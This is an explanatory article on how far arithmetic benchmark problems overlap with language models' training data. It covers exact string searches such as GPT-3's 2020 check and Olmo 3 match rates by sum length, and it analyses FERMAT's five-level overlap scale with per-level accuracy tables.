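# Training-data overlap of arithmetic test problems, by number and operation

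## What it means for a test problem to have been seen

Training-data overlap is the extent to which the problems in a language model's test also occur, whole or in pieces, in the text the model learned from. It matters because a model that answers correctly may have worked out the answer or reproduced something it had stored. One problem, "What is 23 times 18?", with the answer 414, is enough to define the terms. It comes from *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022), which put thousands of such questions to open models and counted how common the numbers were in the training text.

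A test item is a problem together with its correct answer, and a benchmark is a collection of test items. In a question about 23 × 18, the operands are 23 and 18, the numbers the operation acts on. The expression is the calculation 23 × 18 without the words of the question. A combination is a particular operation applied to particular operands.

Suppose somebody searches a model's training text for this item. They might find any of the following:

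- the question in the same words, followed by 414
- the equation 23 × 18 = 414 in symbols, perhaps in a multiplication table
- 18 × 23 = 414
- 23 and 18 a few words apart, in a sentence about two people's ages, with no multiplication in sight
- 23 alone, which is a near certainty in any large body of text
- other multiplications, such as 47 × 6, with neither number in them

A copy of the question followed by 414 gives the model the answer, while practice on 47 × 6 gives it at most a method. The swapped product, 18 × 23, is harder to classify because it is a different string from 23 × 18, and a model that had stored one might fail to use it for the other. But multiplication gives the same result in either order, so Sivakumar and Moosavi (2023) count swapped operands as the same problem in *FERMAT*, a test set for arithmetic. By that convention, the question, the symbolic equation and the swapped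 product are all exact overlap, because the same operands occur together with the same operation in training. Everything lower on the list is partial overlap, where some parts of the item occur but the whole does not.

### Where a model meets text

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers train it in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, which uses general text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is the K2 Team's report on six fully open models. The team pretrained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, some of it generated by other models. It then trained that model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, in a phase that developers call mid-training. The term is recent and has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining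 Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and the final stages that uses less data than pretraining but more than the final stages.

Post-training follows, and it includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on smaller, chosen data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning, developers reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). For mathematics, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is right, so this stage also needs problems with known answers. Arithmetic problems can enter training at any of these points.

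The prompt, the text that a user gives a model along with the question, can also contain solved problems. These don't train the model, since its internal settings stay the same, but they can greatly change its score. Razeghi and colleagues placed 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved problems ahead of each question. With none, GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, got 5.4% of the multiplications and 1.6% of the additions right. With two, it got 35.9% of the multiplications and 88.2% of the additions right. Two examples can hardly teach a model to add, so whatever produced those answers was presumably in place after pretraining, and the examples brought it out. This is why the contents of the pretraining text matter so much here.

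### What a benchmark score takes for granted

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the problem to an exam in which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by using the answer key. Interpreting the mark requires an assumption about what each student saw beforehand, and so does interpreting a benchmark score. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, added two-digit numbers with 76.9% accuracy without examples in the prompt, which looked like a sign of reasoning. Razeghi and colleagues pointed out that the model might have been repeating answers from its training text, given how much of it there was.

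Contamination is the presence in training data of test items, or of material similar enough to raise the score on them. Definitions differ on how similar the material must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers only training on the same questions that the evaluation uses, and lists it among the reasons why many common evaluations give limited insight. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also includes paraphrases, translations and discussions derived from the items. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) includes any training material drawn from roughly the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of a randomly split benchmark.

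Under that last definition, almost no arithmetic problem counts as unseen, because any page of two-digit multiplications resembles 23 × 18 about as closely as one half of a benchmark resembles the other. Angulo and colleagues define contamination more narrowly, as earlier access that lets a system reach its score by some means other than the ability the test is supposed to measure. Practice on other products therefore doesn't contaminate a test of whether a model can multiply, since that is how it learned to, but it does contaminate a test of whether the model can find a method it has never practised.

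*K2-Horizon* lists three ways that benchmark items leak into training data: web pages that quote them, synthetic data built from them, and public datasets that include a benchmark's test portion. The K2 Team's scan found 5,218 matches with test items from GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems, in 966 documents. The team removed those documents but warned that the scan would miss paraphrased or translated items.

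In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model known for strong mathematics, only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition questions. The model produced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, a comparable model from another family. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen's rate was zero. Mathematical skill does not enable anyone to guess the exact wording of the rest of a question, so the MATH-500 problems were almost certainly in Qwen's training text, and its scores on them are hard to trust as a measure of its mathematical ability.

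### Memorisation and generalisation

Memorisation here means answering by recalling a stored item or its answer, and generalisation means correctly answering items that were not in training. Memorisation is usually defined as verbatim reproduction. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) gives that as a prominent definition, and defines generalisation as using underlying patterns to produce something new. The verbatim definition works well for song lyrics but not for arithmetic, because "414" looks the same whether a model stored it or computed it.

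Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, start from this difficulty: a model can give the sum of two numbers without ever having seen the equation. Their remedy is to measure information. Take a training example x, a trained model T, and a reference model R that captures the general process behind the data. The "unintended memorisation" of x is then

H(x | R) − H(x | R, T)

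where H is the length, in bits, of the shortest description of x that is possible with the help of whatever stands after the bar. The quantity is what T adds about this one example beyond what R already supplies. One of their illustrations is a training example that asks for 2 to the power 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. If R can do arithmetic, those digits cost almost nothing to describe, and knowing them counts as generalisation.

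That is a sensible way to measure what a model has absorbed, but it does not show how the model reached its answer. A model that answered 23 × 18 from a stored table would show hardly any unintended memorisation by this measure, because a reference model that can multiply would also produce 414.

Wrong answers can help distinguish memorization from calculation, since no correct calculation leads to them. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had false answers, such as 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473. Each false answer differed from the true one in every digit. Early in training, the model gave the correct sums even for the corrupted items, whose correct answers it had never been shown. Later it learned the false answers almost perfectly, while still adding unseen numbers correctly.

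Du and colleagues then read off the first digit the model was predicting at each layer on the corrupted items. At the second-to-last layer, it was the correct digit about half the time and the memorised false digit about a tenth of the time. At the final layer, it was almost always the false digit. So the model still computed the sum and then overrode it. This was a four-layer model trained only on addition, and large models may well behave differently, but the result is direct evidence that memorisation and generalisation can mix in a single answer.

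Something similar may hold in a large commercial model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit exactly, which combined to give 95. The study found neither a memorised addition table nor the carrying method that schools teach. But a model could simply store the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, so the calculation may include some recall.

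Nobody has drawn a firm line between memorisation and generalisation. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, defines memorisation roughly as learning that involves little generalisation, and concedes that there is no clear demarcation between the two. How new an item must be for a correct answer to count as generalisation is also open to dispute. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a small model made no errors on single-digit problems that were absent from its training data, including 5 + 7, but its accuracy fell sharply when the operands went beyond 9. If generalisation means answering unseen problems correctly, the model had generalised to 5 + 7, but *Too Big to Think* calls the result "narrow extrapolation within the training domain" rather than generalisation.

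### Why researchers use arithmetic

An arithmetic question can be separated into numbers, an operation and wording more cleanly than most other kinds of question. "A euro is 5 yens. How much is 25 euros?" is an item from Sivakumar and Moosavi's test set. Its operands are 5 and 25, its operation is multiplication, and its wording can stay the same while the numbers change. Sivakumar and Moosavi varied 1,111 questions this way, substituting larger numbers, decimals, numbers written as words and so on. A question about the causes of a war could not be varied like this. The answer to an arithmetic question is also a single number, so marking it requires no judgement.

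New test problems are also easy to make. A question with its numbers left blank is a template that anyone can fill in as often as they like. Wu and colleagues wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, that assembles expressions of any length from random operands and operators. They ran it after the release of the Qwen2.5 models, so the resulting test could not have been in those models' training data.

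Generating short problems at random protects against overlap less than it seems to. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and pretraining text runs to trillions of tokens, so a randomly drawn two-digit multiplication may have been on the web for decades. Longer expressions avoid exact overlap, but their parts still overlap with the training data. One RandomCalculation example combines 45 squared, 94 divided by 6, 35 cubed and 81 squared. The full expression has surely never appeared anywhere else, but its operands are very common.

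### Which part, how often, and when

Whether a model has "seen" 23 × 18 is therefore several questions, and the answer can be yes to some and no to others.

Studies differ in which part of a test problem they look for in the training data. For 23 × 18 = 414, Razeghi and colleagues keep separate counts for 23 by itself, 23 within a few words of 18, and 23 within a few words of 414. These counts ignore the operation, so a passage that gives two people's ages as 23 and 18 counts as much as one that multiplies the numbers. Sivakumar and Moosavi sort problems into five levels according to which of the numbers and operations occurred in training, but they ignore the answer.

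How often a model has seen a problem, or others like it, also matters. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) contrasts a model that has seen 3 questions in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason its way through a new question of that kind, while the second can rely on something closer to muscle memory. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeating the exact test items. They pretrained small models, of 34 to 344 million parameters, on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test portion of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Accuracy stayed near that of a model trained on no copies until about 10 copies, and had jumped by around 100.

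The jump disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which suggests that the models had stored whole solutions and little else. However, models this small solve almost none of these problems unaided, so a modest benefit from partial overlap could have gone unnoticed. Even a single copy made the correct solutions markedly more predictable to most of the models, well before there was any effect on accuracy.

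The effect of seeing a test problem also depends on when in training the model saw it. When Schaeffer and colleagues continued pretraining on fresh text, the advantage from the copied test shrank. Fine-tuning on separate MATH problems made the test solutions more predictable to models that had trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test, but less predictable to models that had trained on more, apparently because those models were forgetting what they had stored. A record of one stage can also mislead about the others. Sivakumar and Moosavi's five levels cover only fine-tuning data and examples in the prompt, so they would class a problem as having new numbers if those numbers never occurred there, even if the problem had appeared many times in the pretraining text.

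## Searching the training data for the whole problem

The most direct way to find out whether a model could have memorised 23 × 18 = 414 is to search its training text for that equation. In practice, only the developer can do this unless it has published the text. Repeating the search for every test item gives the share that occur in the training data, which depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the search.

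### How an exact search works

The researcher first chooses which written forms of the problem count as a match, because a computer compares strings of characters, and "23 × 18 =", "23*18" and "23 times 18" are different strings. The researcher also decides whether to include the answer. A search for "23 × 18 =" finds every page that poses the problem in that form, while a search for "23 × 18 = 414" finds only the pages that also give the correct answer.

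Reading through trillions of tokens for every test item would take far too long, but an index avoids this. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) sorts every position in a model's training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, as a dictionary sorts its entries, so that a program can look up a string without reading the rest. Its index for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model, covers all 4.6 trillion tokens of the model's training data, including pretraining. Finding every long match for a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average. For models with public training data, size is therefore no longer a reason to leave pretraining data out of the search.

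Repeats need attention in both the test set and the training text. If a researcher draws 2,000 random additions of numbers from 0 to 99, nearly 190 of them will repeat an earlier one, because there are only 10,000 to draw from. Counting the repeats separately gives some sums more weight than others. In the training text, a worksheet that 50 websites have copied counts as one match if the researcher is checking whether an item occurs, and as 50 if the researcher is counting how often it occurs.

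The researcher must also decide whether the order of the numbers matters. Treating 18 × 23 and 23 × 18 as the same problem, as Sivakumar and Moosavi do, nearly halves the number of distinct additions or multiplications and makes matches more likely. Order always matters in subtraction and division, since 34 − 53 and 53 − 34 have different answers. The match rate is the number of distinct items with at least one match divided by the number of distinct items searched for.

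### What string matching gets wrong

A search for "23 × 18 =" and "23 times 18" would miss all of these:

- "twenty-three times eighteen is four hundred and fourteen"
- a story about a theatre with 23 rows of 18 seats, 414 in all
- a multiplication table with 23 at the head of a row, 18 at the head of a column and 414 where they cross
- the same calculation in a school layout, with 18 written underneath 23
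- a few lines of code that set one variable to 23 and another to 18, multiply them and print the result
- 414 ÷ 18 = 23, which is the same fact in reverse

A researcher can search for more written forms of a problem but can't list them all, so the match rate may be low partly because the search missed some forms.

String matching also finds pages that do not give 414 as the product of 23 and 18. A search for "23 × 18" without the equals sign will find a photograph that measures 23 × 18 cm. With the equals sign, it will still find 123 × 18 = 2214, unless the program checks that no other digit comes right before the 23. It will also find 5 + 23 × 18 = 419 and a pupil's homework with the wrong answer, 404. Requiring the correct answer right after the equals sign removes all of these pages, but it also removes worksheets with the answers printed at the back.

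*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models with public training data, reports a similar problem with short questions. An early version of the developers' tool for finding and removing benchmark questions from the mid-training data mishandled DROP, a test that asks short questions about a passage. They fixed this by checking the question, the answer and the passage separately. The tool relies mainly on the question, and treats a matching answer or passage as supporting evidence when the question is short or has been edited. Arithmetic questions are among the shortest, so searching for the operands and then for the answer nearby would probably work better than searching for one fixed string.

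### The GPT-3 check of 2020

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, reports an early and much-quoted search of this kind. The researchers tested the model on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. For what they called three-digit addition and subtraction, they drew both numbers uniformly from 0 to 999, so a few numbers had fewer than three digits. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 80.2% of the additions and 94.2% of the subtractions right.

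The researchers then searched the training data for these problems in two forms, "NUM1 + NUM2 =" and "NUM1 plus NUM2", with each problem's numbers in place of NUM1 and NUM2. The paper doesn't list the forms for subtraction, which presumably used a minus sign and the word "minus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, and inferred that "only a trivial fraction of the correct answers could have been memorized".

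The inference holds for whole problems in those two forms. GPT-3 answered about 1,600 of the additions correctly, so even if it recalled all 17 of the sums with a match, recall would explain only about 1% of its correct answers. Subtraction had fewer matches than addition but higher accuracy, the opposite of what recall of whole problems would produce. The training text ran to hundreds of billions of tokens, so the sums for all one million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 would have fit in a tiny fraction of it. The count was low because people seldom write out such sums in those forms.

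However, neither form includes the answer, so some of the 19 matches may not have helped the model, and the search would have missed every layout in the list above. It also left out the two-digit problems, where GPT-3 did best, with 100% on addition and 98.9% on subtraction. Those problems were the most likely to have appeared in the training data, because there are only 10,000 possible pairs. Razeghi and colleagues objected to the inference for a different reason, which is that accuracy rises with the frequency of just one operand.

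The GPT-3 researchers also looked at the model's wrong answers and found that it often failed to carry a 1, which turns 347 + 238 into 575 instead of 585. They took this as a sign that the model was trying to do the calculation rather than looking answers up in a table. This is decent evidence against a table of three-digit sums, because errors in such a table would not be expected to follow this pattern. However, a model that had stored only the single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake.

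Later work on longer numbers supports their reading of the errors. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial models, including leading ones from 2025, on 10,000 additions with operands of 1 to 100 digits. The researchers looked for two kinds of mistake. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted a few places to the side. In a "close carry" error, it carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together, these account for 92.4% of errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% by OpenAI's GPT-5.

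No training text could contain a table of all 50-digit sums, so these models must have been calculating in some way when they made errors. Their carrying errors were mostly in columns where the sum was close to the threshold for a carry, as if they had estimated whether a carry was due. A model that never carried would have made errors just as often in columns that add up to 17. The misalignments seem to come from tokenization. GPT-5's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits long numbers into groups of three digits, and GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the length of the operands was a multiple of three.

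### Matches by length in Olmo 3

OpenAI has not published GPT-3's training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the 2020 search. Olmo 3's training data are public, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) searched part of them for sums of three lengths. Dalton tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after each of three stages of post-training: fine-tuning on worked examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

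The test set had 128 sums each for two-, four- and six-digit numbers. Half were random, with a balanced number of carries, and Dalton built the other half around particular carrying patterns, such as a carry that runs through every column. Removing repeats left 98 distinct sums at each length. Two random six-digit sums are almost never the same, so the repeats at that length must come from how Dalton built the set, which is not a random sample of all possible sums.

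Dalton searched 2,581,998 records from the three post-training collections. A sum counted as present if the exact equation in symbols appeared in a prompt or appeared together with its expected answer. Order mattered, so 23 + 18 and 18 + 23 were different sums. The table shows the matches alongside the number of possible sums and the model's accuracy.

| Digits per operand | Possible ordered pairs | Sums found | Accuracy after fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
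|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,100 | 76 of 98 | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| 4 | 81 million | 1 of 98 | 78% | 75% | 82% |
| 6 | 810 billion | 0 of 98 | 64% | 55% | 70% |

These accuracies give equal weight to each group of sums with the same longest run of carries. If every answer counts equally, accuracy is 97.7% to 99.6% at two digits and, for the three stages in order, 68.2%, 60.4% and 72.8% at six digits. Both sets of figures combine prompts that ask for the answer alone with prompts that ask for step-by-step working, and both leave out answers that the model had not finished within 2,048 tokens. Leaving these out makes the final version look more accurate than it is, because it finished under both prompts for only 63 of the 128 six-digit sums.

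Accuracy and overlap both fall as the numbers get longer. But between four and six digits, the matches go only from one to none while accuracy drops by another 12 to 20 percentage points, so something other than exact overlap must be making longer sums harder. The obvious candidate is length itself, since longer sums have more columns for the model to get wrong. Length could also explain the drop from two digits to four.

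The 76 matches out of 98 two-digit sums are also weaker evidence of recall than they might seem. The model gave around 256 two-digit answers at each stage and got between one and six wrong. Even if all those errors were on the 22 sums that the search did not find, the model still got most of the 22 right, though it may have seen them somewhere else.

Dalton did not search the pretraining data, and the paper acknowledges this. According to the file sizes in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), which examined the same collections, the post-training data come to about 4.4 gigabytes and the main pretraining set to 6 terabytes. Dalton therefore searched less than a thousandth of the model's training data. The search also left out the mid-training data, 100 billion tokens that the Olmo team had enriched with mathematics.

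### Why long sums almost never match

The number of possible sums grows much faster than any collection of text. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers (90 × 90), 81 million of four-digit numbers (9,000 × 9,000), and 810 billion of six-digit numbers (900,000 × 900,000). Adding a digit to both operands multiplies the total by 100.

Dalton's 2.58 million records could contain every two-digit sum hundreds of times. If each record held a different four-digit sum, they would cover about 3% of the possible sums, or three in a test of 98. Under the same assumption, they would cover 0.0003% of six-digit sums. The observed drop from 76 matches to one and then none is roughly what these proportions predict, however the model uses its training data.

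The same reasoning can stand in for part of the search that Dalton did not do. Olmo 3's pretraining text has 5.93 trillion tokens, and its tokenizer, like GPT-5's, cuts numbers into pieces of at most three digits. A six-digit sum with its answer therefore takes at least eight tokens: two for each operand, two or more for the answer, and one each for the plus and equals signs. Even if the entire text consisted of six-digit sums, it would have room for only about 740 billion of the 810 billion possible ones. On the overly generous assumption that 1% of the text consists of such sums, with no repeats, it would contain fewer than one in a hundred of the possible sums, and a random test of 98 would include, on average, less than one that appears in the text.

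All 81 million four-digit sums would fit into about 650 million tokens, roughly one part in 9,000 of the pretraining text. A developer could generate them all with a short program, and developers do now generate practice problems this way. So the pretraining data could contain most four-digit sums, though this is unlikely, and a search of post-training data can't rule it out. For six-digit sums, we know without searching that the training data contains almost none of them.

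This reasoning wrongly assumes that all sums are equally likely to appear. Dalton's only four-digit match was 9999 + 1 = 10000. Its second operand has one digit, so it isn't among the 81 million, and it is the sort of sum people write down to show how carrying works. Memorable sums of any length can recur in training text, and a test set built by hand is likely to contain more of them than a random one.

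### From match rates to recall

A near-zero match rate means that the model can have answered very few test problems by repeating stored copies. This conclusion holds only for the problem forms and the data that the researcher searched. For Olmo 3's six-digit sums, the counting argument extends it to all of the training data. The model gets well over half of its finished answers right at that length, so it must be assembling most of its correct answers from something smaller than the whole sum. A search for whole problems cannot determine whether the model has learned a general procedure for adding or a large stock of fragments.

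A high match rate is even harder to interpret, because a match is not evidence that the model used the matching text. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an OLMo model correctly solved a competition problem. One step of its solution calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210, and that step appears character for character in the post-training data. But the formula is standard, so calculation would have produced the same line. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting their matches as causes of the output.

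Sometimes leaked problems do not raise a model's score, even when the whole test has leaked. The Olmo team's tool found all of the GSM8K word problems in the mid-training data. The team then trained one model on the data with the leaked benchmarks and another without them. Removing the leaks lowered the scores on some benchmarks, including DROP, but the model trained without them did better on GSM8K. Following an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, *Olmo 3* attributes this to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the evaluation questions.

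To show that a model is recalling answers from its training data, a researcher has to see how it behaves when the problem changes slightly. Dalton's appendix describes such a test, which compares each sum with others that have the same result and the same pattern of carries. For example, 9998 + 2 has the same answer as 9999 + 1 and carries in the same columns, but people have probably written it down far less often. A model that calculates should do equally well on both, while one that relies on memory should do worse on the less familiar sum. Dalton produced 1,084 valid rewrites of the 384 original sums, but the appendix reports results only for the overlap search.

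The test would work better at some lengths than at others. A rewritten two-digit sum is probably in the training data too, since most two-digit sums are, and at six digits neither version is likely to be there. The test is informative when a small change turns a well-known sum into an obscure one. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports such a case. GPT-3 correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999. When the researchers dropped the last digit of the second number, making the sum 12345678 + 8765432, it gave 99999999 again instead of 21111110. They guessed that the model had memorized the first sum from the internet, where it must be far more common than the second. They did not search the training data to check, but calculation is very unlikely to have produced 99999999 for both sums.

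## Five levels of overlap by number and operation

A search for whole problems finds almost no long sums, so it can't distinguish a sum of familiar numbers from a sum of rare ones. In *FERMAT*, Sivakumar and Moosavi fine-tuned several models on arithmetic questions, and scores rose on many kinds of test item. To find out why, they used a finer scale called Training Dependency Classification, which puts each item at one of five levels according to how much of its expression occurred in the fine-tuning data. The level doesn't depend on the question's wording.

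The table applies the levels to their example, 5 × (2 + 3). Each row has a training expression that would put the item at that level if no other training expression were closer.

| Level | What training contains | Training expression | Shared with 5 × (2 + 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | the same numbers with the same operations, allowing swaps where order makes no difference | (3 + 2) × 5 | the whole calculation |
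| All Numbers | all the numbers, with different operations | (5 − 2) ÷ 3 | 5, 2 and 3 |
| Number and Operation | at least one number and at least one operation | (5 + 3) ÷ 4 | 5, 3 and the addition |
| One Number | a number but none of the operations | 9 − 5 | 5 |
| One Operation | an operation but none of the numbers | 4 + 7 | the addition |

For the test problem 23 × 18, the training expression 18 × 23 counts as Exact, 23 + 18 as All Numbers, 23 × 7 as Number and Operation, 23 + 7 as One Number, and 47 × 6 as One Operation.

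Real training data contain many expressions, and an item takes the highest level that any of them supports. The procedure has these steps:

1. Write the calculation that answers the test item as an expression, and list its numbers and operations.
2. Do the same for every training question.
3. Look for a training expression that is the same calculation, treating 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 as equal. If there is one, the item is Exact.
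4. Otherwise, look for a training expression that contains all the item's numbers. If there is one, the item is All Numbers.
5. Otherwise, look for a training expression that contains at least one of the numbers and at least one of the operations. If there is one, the item is Number and Operation.
6. Otherwise, look for a training expression that contains at least one of the numbers. If there is one, the item is One Number.
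7. Otherwise, the item is One Operation.

Steps 4 and 5 require the matching parts to occur in a single training expression. This inference from the published counts depends on how Sivakumar and Moosavi built their data.

### Training questions and test items from separate sources

Mathematics teachers wrote 100 templates for the training questions, according to *Numbers in the Mist*, a set of lecture slides by Moosavi. In one template, Britney has some knitting needles and buys more, and the model has to give the new total. With 23 and 18 in the blanks, the expression is 23 + 18.

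Sivakumar and Moosavi generated 200,000 questions from these templates, 50,000 for each of four kinds of number: whole numbers up to 1,000, numbers up to 1,000 with one decimal place, numbers up to 1,000 with two decimal places, and whole numbers from 1,000 to a million. They limited answers to 12 digits, which excluded calculations such as 1 ÷ 3.

The 1,111 original test problems came from existing collections, and each needs one or two operations. Other versions of these problems change the numbers. For example, one problem is about changing 25 euros at 5 yens each. One version of it uses "five" and "twenty five", another uses 5.0 and 25.0, and a third uses 5000 and 2500. Other versions use random numbers of a given size.

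There are 19 versions, counting the original. Eighteen cover all 1,111 problems. The other swaps the operands, and the reported percentages imply that it covers 611 problems, for a total of 20,609 test items.

The training templates and the test problems come from independent sources, so even an Exact item does not repeat a training question word for word. Moosavi pairs the euro question with one about 5 packs of 25 cookies. The calculation is the same, but a model that had learned the cookie question would still have to identify the euro question as multiplication.

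The five fine-tuned models are from an earlier period: NT5 (3 million parameters), BART-base (140 million), T5-base and FLAN-base (220 million each), and FLAN-large (770 million). After fine-tuning, FLAN-large got 24.1% of the two-digit items and 11.0% of the four-digit items right. Bie and colleagues, who tested much larger commercial models on bare additions in 2026, call 20 digits a moderate length. The FERMAT percentages are too old to use for estimating how well a current model does arithmetic.

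### What "seen" has to mean

Moosavi describes an Exact item as one whose numbers and operations "are seen during finetuning". That could mean that each part occurred somewhere in the 200,000 questions, or that all the parts occurred together in one question. Sivakumar and Moosavi do not describe the matching rule on the front page of their repository. The released code might show which meaning is correct, but they note on that page that the code folder is "still being updated".

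To reach the Exact or All Numbers level, an item's numbers apparently have to appear together in one training expression, not just somewhere in the training data. The 50,000 training questions with whole numbers up to 1,000 contain 130,000 numbers, an average of about 130 appearances for each whole number in the range, and Sivakumar and Moosavi expected all of these numbers to occur in training. Three versions of the test use only numbers from this range (two-digit numbers, three-digit numbers, and random whole numbers up to 1,000), for a total of 3,333 items. If a number counted as seen wherever it occurred, all 3,333 would be Exact or All Numbers, but only 1,282 of the 20,609 items in the whole test reach those levels.

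For an item to count as Number and Operation, the number and the operation must appear together in the same training expression. All four operations occur thousands of times in the training questions. If the number and the operation could come from different questions, every item with a number from the training questions would qualify, and the One Number level would be empty, but it has 336 items.

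The published examples fit this reading. In another set of slides, *Numerical Reasoning in NLP*, Moosavi matches the euro question with one about 25 apples at 5 cents each, and again both numbers are in the same question.

The stricter meaning makes the top levels hard to reach. Training included 5,000 additions of two whole numbers up to 1,000, out of about a million possible ordered pairs. If the training pairs are an even sample, a random addition in this range has at most a 1% chance of an Exact match, even with swaps allowed. Matches are much less likely with three numbers. The 30,000 training expressions with three whole numbers in this range cover at most 180,000 of a billion ordered triples, so fewer than one random triple in 5,000 would reach even All Numbers. Just over half of the original test problems, 580 of 1,111, have three numbers.

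### Cases the definitions leave open

Moosavi's slides name the One Number level without explaining it. The name suggests exactly one shared number, but the level has to cover any training expression that shares some but not all of a problem's numbers and none of its operations. Otherwise, some problems would fit no level. For example, if the closest training expression to 5 × (2 + 3) is 5 − 3, the two share two of the problem's three numbers and neither of its operations, so the problem doesn't fit All Numbers or Number and Operation.

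The item 2 × (5 + 3) is harder to classify. It has the same three numbers and two operations as 5 × (2 + 3), but equals 16 instead of 25. The procedure above puts it at All Numbers, which seems the most sensible choice even though that level requires different operations. Under the wording in the slides, it would be Exact because the model has seen all the numbers and operations, but it shouldn't be, since no swap that preserves the result turns one expression into the other.

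It is also unclear how a short item is classified when it matches part of a longer training expression. If the test item is 2 + 3 and training contains 5 × (2 + 3), the full sum appears as a step towards another answer. Counting this as Exact makes sense for checking whether the model has trained on the sum, but less sense for checking whether it has stored the answer, since the training answer was 25. The counts at the top two levels look high for an even sample of pairs, possibly because they include partial matches. The 12-digit limit could also explain the high counts, because it favours certain divisors and so makes some pairs of numbers more common.

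The scale has no level for items that share nothing with the training data. FERMAT doesn't need one, because every item uses addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and the models were trained on all four. A test that included square roots would need a sixth level. Without such a level, the scale has no comparison group free of overlap. One Operation comes closest, but a model trained on 20,000 two-number additions has had a lot of relevant practice before it is tested on a new one.

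### Accuracy at each level

An appendix to FERMAT gives the number of correct and incorrect answers at each level for all five models. The percentages below follow from those counts.

| Level | Items | Share of test | FLAN-large | FLAN-base | T5-base | BART-base | NT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 445 | 2.2% | 45.8% | 44.9% | 32.8% | 32.8% | 14.2% |
| All Numbers | 837 | 4.1% | 37.6% | 36.3% | 25.8% | 27.7% | 12.9% |
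| Number and Operation | 13,686 | 66.4% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 12.3% | 14.6% | 3.8% |
| One Number | 336 | 1.6% | 14.6% | 20.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 3.9% |
| One Operation | 5,305 | 25.7% | 9.4% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| All items | 20,609 | 100% | 19.7% | 17.7% | 11.1% | 12.3% | 3.6% |

One of the published counts is a misprint. For T5-base at All Numbers, the appendix lists 621 incorrect answers and 261 correct, a total of 882, but the other four models have 837 items at that level. Swapping the last two digits of 261 gives 216, which brings the total to 837. The paper's separate results for the 19 versions confirm the correction, since they imply that T5-base got 2,294 items right altogether, which is the sum across the five levels with 216. The percentages in the table use 216.

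Sivakumar and Moosavi plotted the results for FLAN-large and T5-base, and concluded that a model is more likely to answer correctly if more of the expression appeared in its training data. For those two models, accuracy falls at every step down the scale. FLAN-base, however, did better at One Number (20.2%) than at Number and Operation (19.6%), and so did NT5, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Neither exception means much, because One Number has only 336 items, and three fewer correct answers from FLAN-base or one fewer from NT5 would restore the order.

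A bigger weakness is that two thirds of the test falls into Number and Operation. The test problem 5 × (2 + 3) would be placed at this level if the training data contained 5 × (2 + 4), which differs from it by a single digit, or 5 + 90, which shares one number and one operation with it. The level therefore indicates very little about how familiar a problem was, yet it contains nearly three quarters of FLAN-large's correct answers (2,990 of 4,055). Dividing the level by how many numbers matched would have been more informative.

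FLAN-large got 204 Exact items right, which is 5% of its correct answers. Recall of whole calculations from the fine-tuning questions can therefore explain at most that 5%. The model must have reached the other 95% in some other way, or learned those answers before fine-tuning.

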